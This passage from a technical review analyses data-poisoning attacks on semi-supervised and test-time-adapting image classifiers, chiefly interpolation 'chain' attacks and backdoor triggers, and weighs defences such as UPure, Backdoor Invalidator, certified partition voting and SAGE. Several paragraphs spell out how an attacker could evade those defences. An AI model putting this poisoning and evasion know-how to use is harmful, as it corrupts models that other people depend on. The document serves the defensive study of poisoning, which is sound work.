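With FixMatch on CIFAR-10 at the 0.1% rate, this reduced the success rate to 12%. The best threshold was 0.90 for MNIST and 0.85 for CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues found these values by testing several against the attack, which a real defender could not do without knowing the attack in advance.

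Client selection would be much less useful against an ordinary chain. When one organisation trains a model on pictures from the web, there are no clients to reject. Even in federated training, an attacker could publish a chain where honest users would collect it. The poison would then reach the server through honest clients, whose updates might look normal if many of them had collected it. Weighting by accuracy would not help either, because a model poisoned with a chain is as accurate as a clean one.

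### Models that learn after release

Some models keep learning from unlabelled inputs while in use. In test-time adaptation, a released model adjusts to the pictures it receives, for example when fog has changed how they look. Attackers can submit pictures too. None of the attacks described here needs a chain of unlabelled examples.

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), Wu, Jia and colleagues put 10 malicious pictures into a batch of 200 distorted ImageNet pictures. Across six adaptation methods, the model gave the attacker's label to a chosen picture that the attacker had not altered in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials. The main cause was the way many networks normalise a batch, rather than guessed labels. These networks subtract the batch's average from each internal value and divide by the batch's spread, so an extreme picture changes the calculation for all the others.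 The success rate was highest for the method that recalculates only these statistics and guesses no labels.

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. Ten poisoned images reduced one model's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%. That model adapts by predicting how far an image has been rotated, so again the attack does not depend on guessed classes.

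Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that such attackers have unrealistic advantages. Wu and colleagues' attacker knows the model's current weights and other users' pictures, and Cong and colleagues' attacker submits all the poison before adaptation begins. With stricter limits on the attacker, Su and colleagues found adaptation methods "more robust than previously believed", though their own attack still did damage.

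Guessed labels can also go wrong without an attacker. The test-time reinforcement learning of Zuo and colleagues rewards a language model for giving its most frequent answer, which may be wrong. Suppose the model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and various other answers the rest of the time, and that each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer. After three rounds, the wrong answer has a probability of 87% and the right one 8%. Sampling more answers before picking the most frequent one would not help, because it would make the wrong answer more likely to win.

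## 2021 to 2026: purified data, certified training and what they would do to a chain

Most later defences for unlabelled data were designed to stop backdoors. Some alter the pictures, or the way the model uses its guesses, so that the model cannot learn a trigger. Others divide the data among many models and let them vote, which limits the damage a few inserted pictures can do. None of the studies that introduced these defences tested them against a chain. Their success rates come from other attacks, so the effect on a chain can only be inferred from how each defence works.

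### UPure: disturbing the fine detail

The grid trigger of Shejwalkar and colleagues is a fine pattern, so a defender can try to spoil it by disturbing the fine detail in every unlabelled picture. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025) does this with a method called UPure. UPure uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. A CIFAR-10 picture becomes a 32 by 32 table of numbers for each colour. UPure changes the 16 by 16 block of numbers for the finest patterns, then converts the table back into a picture.

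Lee and colleagues tried setting the block to zero, replacing it with the same block from a random labelled picture, and adding random noise to it. The table gives their results for FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with the grid trigger. The last column converts their signal-to-noise figures into a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel, in brightness levels out of 255.

| Treatment | Accuracy | Attack success | Change per pixel |
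|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.80% | 97.54% | 0 |
| Zeroing | 90.52% | 0.72% | 5.7 |
| Replacing | 88.86% | 0.00% | 7.5 |
| Adding noise | 91.05% | 0.00% | 1.4 |

They chose noise for their main experiments. In the best case, FlexMatch on STL-10, the noise reduced the attack success rate from 99.78% to 0% without lowering accuracy. The worst case was ReMixMatch, a successor to MixMatch, on CIFAR-10, where the rate fell from 83.65% to only 29.62%.

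In the same comparison, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate with FixMatch on CIFAR-10 to 3.62%, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues had reduced it only to 81.5%. The difference may be due to the amount of clean data. Lee and colleagues say they fine-tuned on "5% of the labeled data", which would be 2,500 pictures if they mean all of CIFAR-10. Elsewhere, they say they used the model's own labelled training set, which had only 100 pictures. If they used 2,500, the result supports Carlini's expectation that fine-tuning works when there is enough clean data.

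### A filtered chain is still a chain

A filter is linear if filtering a weighted sum of two pictures gives the same weighted sum of the two filtered pictures. Blurring is linear, and so is setting fixed wave patterns to zero. For any linear filter F and any image in a pixel-blended chain,

$$F\big((1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*\big) = (1-\alpha)\,F(x') + \alpha\,F(x^*)$$

The filtered chain is therefore a chain between the filtered source and the filtered target, with the same blend weights.

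Take a blur that replaces a pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. If the three pixels are 200, 200 and 80 in the source, the blurred value is 160. If they are 100, 40 and 40 in the target, it is 60. The blend at α = 0.25 has the values 175, 160 and 70, which average 135. Blending the two blurred values gives 0.75 × 160 + 0.25 × 60, which is also 135. (Real pixels take whole-number values, so rounding adds a tiny error.)

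Filtering does not open gaps in the chain either, because

$$\lVert F(x_\beta) - F(x_\alpha)\rVert = |\beta-\alpha|\;\lVert F(x^*) - F(x')\rVert$$

A blur or a zeroed block cannot increase the distance between two pictures, so no step in the chain gets longer after filtering. The same is true of a chain made with an image generator, even though its pictures do not lie on a straight line.

Purification can open new gaps at the ends of a chain. UPure purifies only the unlabelled pictures, so the first chain image loses fine detail that the labelled source keeps. The target may also still have its fine detail when the finished model classifies it. Judging by the spread of pixel values in the dataset, two unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures differ by roughly 90 brightness levels per pixel, so a change of 5.7 levels from zeroing is about 6% of the length of a chain. The largest gap in a chain of 50 randomly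 placed images averages about 9%, and such chains often succeed.

Filtering is more likely to defeat the variant of Carlini's attack used against a known pretrained model. In that variant, the source is the target plus a barely visible adversarial change δ, which filtering turns into F(δ). The filtered chain still connects its two ends, but the filtered source may no longer fool the model. If it doesn't, the chain spreads the target's true class. An attacker who knows the defender's filter can allow for it when calculating δ.

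### Noise and blanked-out patches

Adding noise is not a linear filter, because each picture gets different noise. In an evenly spaced chain of 50 images, neighbours differ by about 1.8 brightness levels per pixel. UPure's noise would raise this to about 2.6, a small change compared with the shifts and distortions that FixMatch already applies. More noise did weaken Carlini's attack, so a stronger version of UPure might work against a chain, but it would probably reduce accuracy.

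Replacing the fine detail would disturb a chain more, because neighbouring images would receive detail from different labelled pictures. It also reduced accuracy more than the other two treatments did.

UPure's printed procedure includes another step that could matter more than any of these. After purifying a picture, the program blanks out a random patch and puts the result back into the dataset. FixMatch normally blanks out patches only in the strongly altered copy, but with UPure the weakly altered copy, which supplies the pseudo-label, would also have a hole. Chain neighbours would have holes in different places, and the model could assign the target's class to a blend that lost the part most like the source. This might break a link in the chain, but the outcome is hard to predict because consistency training teaches the model to give the same label despite such holes.

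A defender who also wants to run Carlini's straight-line check should do so before purifying the data, because noise and random patches move a chain's examples off the straight line, although zeroing does not.

### Backdoor Invalidator: a filter, exclusions and mixing

Backdoor Invalidator, the defence that Wang and colleagues proposed in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, also starts by filtering the pictures, but changes the training as well. It has three components:

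- A Gaussian filter blurs both the labelled and the unlabelled pictures.
- Complementary labels replace pseudo-labels in the first stage of training. The model learns which classes a picture probably does not belong to, instead of the one to which it does.
- In the second stage, trigger mix-up blends each confidently labelled unlabelled picture with a labelled one. The labelled picture always makes up at least half of the blend, so a trigger ends up appearing with labels of every class.

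The defence reduced the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%. That average must cover only the two strongest triggers, because the other three attacks in the study never succeeded more than 36% of the time. Wang and colleagues also used FixMatch to test the defence's components separately against the grid trigger.

| Components | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, attack success |
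|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 93.8% | 71.1% | 91.8% |
| Gaussian filter | 92.6% | 8.9% | 59.4% | 11.2% |
| Complementary labels | 86.4% | 1.2% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Trigger mix-up | 93.9% | 26.7% | 70.4% | 53.8% |
| All three | 93.4% | 2.5% | 65.4% | 3.2% |

The filter provides much of the protection against the grid. By the argument above, it would have almost no effect on a chain. Because it also blurs the labelled source, it leaves no gap between that source and the start of the chain.

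On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian filter reduced accuracy by 1.6 points in Wang and colleagues' study and by 28 points in Lee and colleagues' study. Wang's team used 4,000 labels, while Lee's used 100 and blurred only the unlabelled pictures. The strength of the blur may also have differed.

### Would complementary labels stop the label from spreading?

For each unlabelled picture, the program considers every class j and draws the label "not j" with probability

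$$(1 - g_j)\,\sigma$$

Here $g_j$ is the model's predicted probability for class j, and σ is the share of unlabelled images for which the model assigns the same class to the weakly and strongly altered copies. Suppose that σ is 0.8 and that the model gives a chain image a probability of 0.97 for "bird", the attacker's label, and 0.02 for "dog", the target's true class. The model trains on "not dog" 78% of the time and on "not bird" 2% of the time. This training still favours "bird" over "dog", so the attacker's label can still pass from one image to the next.

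It would probably weaken along the chain, though, because the exclusions have no confidence threshold to restore it to full strength at each link. If the model spreads the exclusions evenly over the wrong classes, they agree on average with the prediction it drew them from. Training on them is then much like training on soft labels, which do not get stronger from link to link. The drop in accuracy to 86.4% fits this, since it suggests that correct labels spread less well too.

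Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, complementary labels lead to the same best classifier as ordinary pseudo-labels. Their guarantee, like those for self-training, limits only the average error, so it does not protect a target chosen by an attacker.

In the second stage, training again uses pseudo-labels with a threshold. Their weight starts at zero and rises to 0.8 by the end if the schedule follows the usual cosine curve. (The printed formula omits a factor of π, without which the weight would reach only about 0.18.) In this stage, a chain could work as it does in plain FixMatch. But if the model is already confident from the first stage that the target is a dog, "dog" will probably spread back along the chain and block the attacker's label. The attacker would do better with an atypical target that the model is still unsure about.

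Mixing might also hinder the chain. It trains the model to divide the label of a blended picture in the same proportions as the blend, whereas a chain needs the model to label blends that are mostly dog as "bird". MixMatch mixes pictures in a similar way, and Carlini's chains succeeded less often against it than against FixMatch. But the attack still worked against MixMatch, and other differences between the two methods could explain its lower success rate.

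Backdoor Invalidator seems more likely than UPure to interfere with a chain, because it changes how labels spread. It also lowers accuracy when labels are scarce. With four labels per class, it reached 78.1% on CIFAR-10, about 10 points below the accuracy Sohn and colleagues reported for plain FixMatch with the same number of labels.

### Training many models and letting them vote

A defender can also limit the effect of inserted pictures without knowing anything about the attack. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k parts, trains one model on each, and gives a new picture the class with the most votes. Each example goes into exactly one part, so adding or removing an example changes one model and at most one vote.

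The rule that assigns each example to a part must depend only on that example. Levine and Feizi add up a picture's pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the part number, so inserting a picture cannot move any other picture to a different part. They also sort the pictures within each part and fix the random numbers used in training, so the same part always produces the same model.

The vote comes with a certificate, a proof that the prediction cannot change if an attacker adds or removes at most a stated number of training examples. If the winning class c has $n_c$ votes and another class c′ has $n_{c'}$, that number is

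$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if c′ comes before c in the list of classes and 0 otherwise, because the earlier class wins a tie. The formula divides by 2 because moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. Fifty inserted examples can narrow the gap by at most 100, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe against them.

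Each model learns from only a small part of the data, which lowers its accuracy. In the table, the median certificate is the largest number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test pictures are correctly classified and provably safe.

| Data | Parts | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
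| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |

No certificate can exceed half the number of parts, so 50 parts cannot cover a chain of 50 images. With 250 parts, a certificate of that size is possible, but accuracy drops to 55.65%, compared with 96.38% for Carlini's network trained with every label.

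*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) strengthens the guarantee by training more models on overlapping parts of the data. An inserted example then reaches several models, but these hold the same share of the votes as before. Some of them would have voted for the wrong class anyway, so the attacker gains less. On CIFAR-10, this raised the certified share of test pictures by up to 3.87 percentage points. The original method certifies just over 46% of pictures against 10 insertions and about 34% against 20, so even with the improvement, most pictures have no certified protection against a chain of 50.

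### A vote with divided unlabelled data

These results are for supervised training, where every example has a label. For semi-supervised learning, the defender could give every model the same trusted labelled set and divide only the unlabelled pictures among the models. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the theorem that allows this. It covers any dataset with a clean portion, which all models may share, and a suspect portion, which the defender splits.

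Suppose that a builder divides 50,000 unlabelled pictures into 250 parts of 200 and trains one FixMatch model on each part, together with the shared labels. For the attacker's target, 180 models vote "dog", 40 vote "bird" and 30 vote for other classes. The lead is 140 votes. In the worst case, every inserted picture turns one "dog" vote into a "bird" vote:

| Insertions | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|
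| 0 | 180 | 40 |
| 50 | 130 | 90 |
| 69 | 111 | 109 |
| 70 | 110 | 110 |

The certificate holds for up to 69 insertions, or 70 if "dog" comes first in the list of classes and wins the tie, so it covers a chain of 50 images however the attacker made them. The source example's label is correct, so a trusted labelled set can include it without weakening the proof.

The proof holds only if the models share no information during training. Each model must guess labels for its own 200 pictures, and the builder must not set thresholds or learn image features from the pooled unlabelled data.

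An ordinary chain would do much less damage than the worst case. If its 50 images are assigned to parts at random, about 205 parts receive none, 41 receive one and 4 receive two or more. A single image from the middle of a chain has no neighbours to take its label from. An attacker who knows the assignment rule can move an image to another part by changing one pixel by one brightness level, and could therefore build a complete short chain in each of 70 parts. At ten images per chain, that takes 700 images, or 1.4% of the unlabelled data, which is more than Carlini's attacker is allowed to add. It is unknown how many images a chain would need among only 200 clean ones.

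Nobody has measured the accuracy of this arrangement, but it is likely to be low, because FixMatch gets its accuracy from tens of thousands of unlabelled pictures and each model here has 200. The vote is also worthwhile only if it is more accurate than a classifier trained on the trusted labels alone, since poisoned unlabelled pictures cannot affect that classifier. On CIFAR-10, such a classifier can be built on a pretrained model such as DINOv2, which makes it hard to beat.

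A run-off might waste fewer votes. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes one, introduced by Rezaei and colleagues, in which all models choose between the top two classes in a second round. If the 30 remaining models all preferred "dog" to "bird", the lead would grow to 170, and an attacker would have to change about 85 models to overturn the result, unless making a third class win took fewer changes.

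### Certificates that do not cover inserted pictures

Levine and Feizi also have a semi-supervised version, whose certificate covers changed labels but not inserted pictures. Its figures look much better, with 89.02% accuracy and a median certificate of 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts. The defender divides only the labels, and every model learns from the entire unlabelled set, which Levine and Feizi assume to be clean.

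A chain breaks that assumption in two ways. One inserted picture reaches all 1,000 models, so it could in theory change every vote. It can also change which labels each model gets, because this version sorts all pictures and assigns labels by position in the sorted list. A picture inserted near the start shifts every later picture by one place, and so into a different part.

In practice, this version might still resist a chain. For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi use the unlabelled pictures only to learn image features, with SimCLR, which does not guess class labels. They then train simple classifiers on those features with the labelled examples alone. Without pseudo-labels, the attacker's label has no obvious way to spread along a chain. This resistance would come from the training method, and the certificate would not guarantee it.

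Hammoudeh and Lowd divide the features among the models instead of the examples, so each model trains on a few pixels of every picture. Their median certificate on CIFAR-10 covers changes to 13 pixel positions, even if the attacker changes those positions in every training picture. It does not cover a chain, because every model would train on some pixels of each inserted picture.

### Guessing labels inside each part

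In graph data, where the links between examples are known, Gosch and colleagues have shown that pseudo-labels can restore much of the accuracy lost to partitioning. They study graph neural networks, which classify an example partly by its neighbours. In one of their datasets, Cora-ML, which has seven classes, dividing the labels into 281 parts leaves only about four in each, fewer than the number of classes. Even with 80 parts, the vote is only about 40% accurate, compared with 78.77% for a single model.

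The remedy is to generate extra labels separately within each part. Label propagation first spreads the part's few labels along the links, and the program adds the most confident results for each class to the training set. A network trained on the enlarged set then adds more pseudo-labels in the same way. This brings accuracy back to around 80%. The certificate remains valid because each model's pseudo-labels come only from its own part's labels, so a changed label still affects only one vote.

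They treat links similarly, keeping a fraction of them in each part and predicting more between examples that probably share a class. This gives a certificate against inserted and deleted links, which covers chains in which an attacker connects a source to a target by adding links between examples already in the graph. Each new link can change one vote.

The guarantee does not cover a chain of new examples. All parts share the full set of examples and their features, which Gosch and colleagues assume the attacker cannot change, so an inserted example would reach every model. They mention a certificate by Lai and colleagues that covers inserted examples, but it is probabilistic and applies to a different setting. The sharing also explains part of the recovery in accuracy, because each model can spread its labels over the entire graph, which models with only 200 unlabelled pictures each could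 not do.

### Data cleaning in 2026

Certified training allows for some poison reaching the models. Data cleaning is meant to remove it first, but most cleaning methods rely on labels. For example, Deep k-NN flags an example if its label disagrees with the labels of similar examples. Chain images have no labels. A defender could check their pseudo-labels instead, but after a successful attack these agree with the labels of neighbouring images, most of which are also in the chain.

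SAGE, by Han and colleagues, can work without the labels of the examples it checks. It compares each one with a small set G of verified examples, by default two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on CIFAR-100 measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ between candidate i and verified example j, and the candidate's score is

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

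Here $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean example, and the learned number τ controls how strongly the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes the candidate if the score is at least 0.5. Against three targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average and removed no more than 2% of the data. It was less effective against backdoor attacks, one of which still succeeded 46% of the time.

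Han and colleagues tested only supervised training. In semi-supervised learning, the labelled set could supply the clean examples, and a reviewer would have to find two chain images. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of subtly altered poisons. Blends from the middle of a chain should be easier to spot.

Suppose τ is 10 and both confirmed poisons come from the middle of the chain. A neighbouring blend has a similarity of 0.9 to each of them and 0.5 to all 20 clean examples. Its score is 0.85, so SAGE removes it. A blend near the source looks like a normal bird, with a similarity of 0.9 to the two clean birds, 0.6 to the poisons and 0.3 to everything else. Its score is 0.05, so it stays. SAGE would remove the middle of the chain and leave both ends, which could be enough to stop the attack, because the label has to cross the middle to reach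 the target. A chain of realistic generated pictures would be harder for both the reviewer and the similarity measure.

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, screen unlabelled data intended for self-supervised training, which learns features without class labels. Their detectors are standard classifiers that use features from ImageBind, a pretrained model. They tested these detectors on 176,200 images with three adversarial attacks. Such a detector has to learn from examples of an attack, and theirs were given no blends. A defender could easily make blends for training, but the closest existing test, the overlay detector of Knauer and colleagues, flagged too many clean images to be of much use.

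Routine curation may be a greater obstacle to a chain than either method. Gupta and Passerone report that the makers of DINOv2 removed near-duplicates from a pool of 1.2 billion web images before selecting 142 million for training. Chain images are near-duplicates of one another by design. If a curator keeps no two images closer than 5% of the distance from source to target, at most 21 images of a pixel-blended chain survive. The attack might still work, since chains of 25 images succeeded in about half of Carlini's shortened runs, though those runs used only half of the unlabelled data. An attacker might also evade the duplicate check by shifting or recolouring the images, as with Carlini's clustering check.
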